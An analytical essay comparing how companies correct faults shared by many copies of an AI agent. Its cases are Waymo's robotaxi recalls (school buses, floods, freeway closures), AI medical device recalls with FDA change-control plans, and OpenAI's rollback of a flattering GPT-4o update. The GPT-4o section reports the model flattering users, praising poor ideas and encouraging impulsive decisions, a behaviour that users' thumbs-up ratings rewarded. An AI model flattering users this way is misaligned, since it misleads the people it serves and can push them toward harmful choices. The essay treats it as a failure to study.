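Shared faults also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose a hospital has one copy of a model draft drug orders and another copy check them. Let $p$ be the chance that one copy gets an order wrong, and $\beta$ the share of those errors that come from a fault both copies have. Then

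$$P(\text{both wrong}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If each copy is wrong on 1% of orders and the copies share no faults, both are wrong on one order in 10,000. If half of each copy's errors come from a shared fault, both are wrong on about one order in 200, so the second copy catches only about half of the first one's mistakes. A pharmacist or a rule-based checker is more likely to fail on different orders than the first copy does. A model from another company may also be more likely to, though models trained on similar data can have similar faults.

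Because the copies are identical, one correction can reach them all, whereas nobody can fix a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers overnight. But one update can also introduce a new fault into every car in the fleet.

### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. Each feature makes sense on its own, which is probably why the problem was easy to miss.

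The regulators' files give this sequence:

- 22 September 2025: a Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to the same day.
- 17 October: NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about Atlanta, and estimates that 2,000 vehicles use the system.
- 30 October: Waymo's engineers have found the fault, and a company safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.
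- 5 to 17 November: Waymo updates the cars in stages.
- 24 November: the head of NHTSA's defects office asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin, and whether it plans to file a recall for any fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).
- 10 December: Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles.
- 12 and 14 January 2026: Waymo cars pass two more stopped school buses in Austin, according to reports from the school district that NTSB cites.
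- 6 November 2026: NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo owns all the cars in this recall and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed, so nobody had to bring one in. The filing mattered because it put the fault and the remedy on the public record, where NHTSA could compare them with how the cars behaved afterward.

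Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated their software. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), although Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. A remote worker's wrong answer contributed to an incident on 12 January, so the driving software may not have been the only cause. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025 but keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

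Most of the violations could come after even a fairly good fix if the cars drove much more afterwards. For example, if they covered 20 million miles with the fault, with one violation per million miles, and then 120 million miles after a fix that cut the rate by 80%, there would be 20 violations before the fix and 24 after it. These mileages are invented, but Waymo's weekly mileage did roughly double between October 2025 and March 2026. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The update clearly didn't prevent every violation, though, and a partial fix is hard to defend when children are crossing the road.

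### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried to fix its cars' behaviour around freeway roadworks several times. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. After the later incidents involving the seven cars in the Bay Area, Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

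Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

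California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order applied only in California.

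On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November. It was still developing one for the closed-lane fault and had reported no collisions or injuries from it.

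Press counts for the November recalls differ. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving machines, notes a report that they covered 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the filing for the June recall decision. Rivers, using the November documents, gives 4,488 for each recall. The number probably rose from one recall to the next largely because the fleet was growing.

| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Correction |
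|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Update finished 17 November 2025; NHTSA is examining whether it was adequate |
| Entering flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April; permanent fix still in development at filing |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Update finished 29 June; further closed-lane incidents from October |
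| Entering closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; permanent fix in development |
| Misreading manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished 6 November |

The flood recall shows that a company can act quickly by narrowing the operating domain without changing the software's abilities. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo restricted driving the same day in places and weather where fast roads might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such a restriction needs much less new evidence than a repair, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. However, staying off freeways moves trips to ordinary streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. Similarly, if a text agent that handles billing starts sending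 refunds to the wrong people, its owner can withdraw the refund tool within minutes and look for the cause afterwards.

The freeway ban is good evidence that someone can ground a fleet, as the protection view claims. The DMV acted two days after the last group of cars drove into roadworks. The ban is weaker evidence that regulators prevent harm, because similar incidents had been happening since April and it was partly luck that nobody on a road crew got hurt.

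### AI medical devices

Copies of a medical device often share faults too, because every hospital that buys one may get the same software. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 to 182 recalls, so about 6% had at least one recall. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function.

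Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. Many devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an older one, often without the FDA requiring a new test on patients. This would help explain why so many of the recalls came soon after authorisation, because hospitals would have been finding faults that a trial might have found first. But the study can't show that a lack of trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because they sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault.

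A manufacturer that wants to improve its model faces a different problem. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company normally has to ask the FDA for a new authorisation, which can take months. That discourages frequent updates, including useful ones. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

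1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making them, including what data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what result counts as a pass.
3. An assessment of the risks and benefits, including how one change might affect another.

For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company might promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans that weren't used to develop it, without more false alarms. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it finds 88%, the old version stays in use. The company can't use the plan to make the software detect tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

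Waymo's school-bus fault suggests where such a plan can fail. A change that improved the car's predictions of other road users could easily have passed every test of prediction and still have made the car drive past a bus. A plan approved in advance catches only the side effects it tests for, and people are bad at listing side effects they haven't seen. The plan also does little for a fault nobody foresaw, though the company can still withdraw the device or restore the previous version.

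### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a fault of this kind in April 2025, but its updates were much faster. Over 24 and 25 April, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas, agreed with users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o was mainly a chatbot and took few actions, but office agents often run on the same kind of centrally hosted model, so a company can correct them in the same way.

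In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what went wrong. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and it released the new version.

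Users noticed the problem almost at once, and many posted examples online. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus case to the last updated car.

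The comparison slightly favors OpenAI because it could restore a previous version that people had already used widely and investigate later, while Waymo wrote and tested new software. Going back to the release before August might have been quicker, but the cars would have lost any other improvements made since, perhaps including other safety fixes.

Restoring the old model also didn't undo the effects of earlier conversations. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 of them made a harmful decision because of the flattery before the rollback, such as stopping a medication, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody knows the real number, because OpenAI could see what the model had written but not who had quit a job or ended a relationship as a result. By contrast, when a Waymo passes a school bus, a camera on the bus may well record it.

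### Does fast updating favour either kind of agent?

A company can now update both kinds of agent quickly if it runs all the copies. Updates are much slower if it has sold the copies or given them away. A robot in somebody's home may be offline, or its owner may refuse the update. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it after its developer finds a fault. No software update can fix a worn joint or a badly placed camera. So unless the fault is in the hardware, the speed of a correction probably depends more on who owns the copies than on whether the agent has a body.

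Showing that the fix works takes longer. Suppose a faulty car passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it meets, and its maker wants to show that a fix has cut the rate to below one in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, the maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If 3,000 cars each meet one stopped bus per school day, the fleet will collect them in ten days. But if the fix did nothing, the cars would illegally pass about 30 of those buses while children were nearby.

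The company could update 300 cars first. If the fix didn't work, those cars would commit only about three violations in ten days, but the other 2,700 together would still illegally pass nearly three school buses a day. The company could prevent that by taking those 2,700 cars off the road around school hours, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do. Even then, the test would take the 300 cars 100 school days, and no software version drives enough miles for a similar test of deaths.

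A text agent's developer can usually replay 30,000 saved cases overnight without exposing anyone to the results. Replaying works best for faults that a saved case can reveal, such as a dose given in the wrong unit. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to catch this way because OpenAI had no test for it and users' ratings favored the flattering responses.

Fast updates can make assurance worse. A company that can fix anything within a week may feel less pressure to test before release, and each fix can introduce a new fault. Waymo's record on freeways suggests that a repair can also handle the cases engineers have seen but fail on a new variation of them.

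Companies and regulators could find out how common this is by publishing three measures for every serious fault: the error rate per relevant encounter before and after the fix, the time from the first known case to the last corrected copy, and the number of similar faults in the following year. If fixes to text agents lasted more often than fixes to machines, the physics view would be right that fresh evidence is the bottleneck. If fleets whose operators could lose a licence corrected faults faster and more permanently than office agents, that would favour the protection view. If most of the harm from both kinds of agent came before anyone noticed the fault, faster updates would matter less than limits on what a new version may do in its first weeks.
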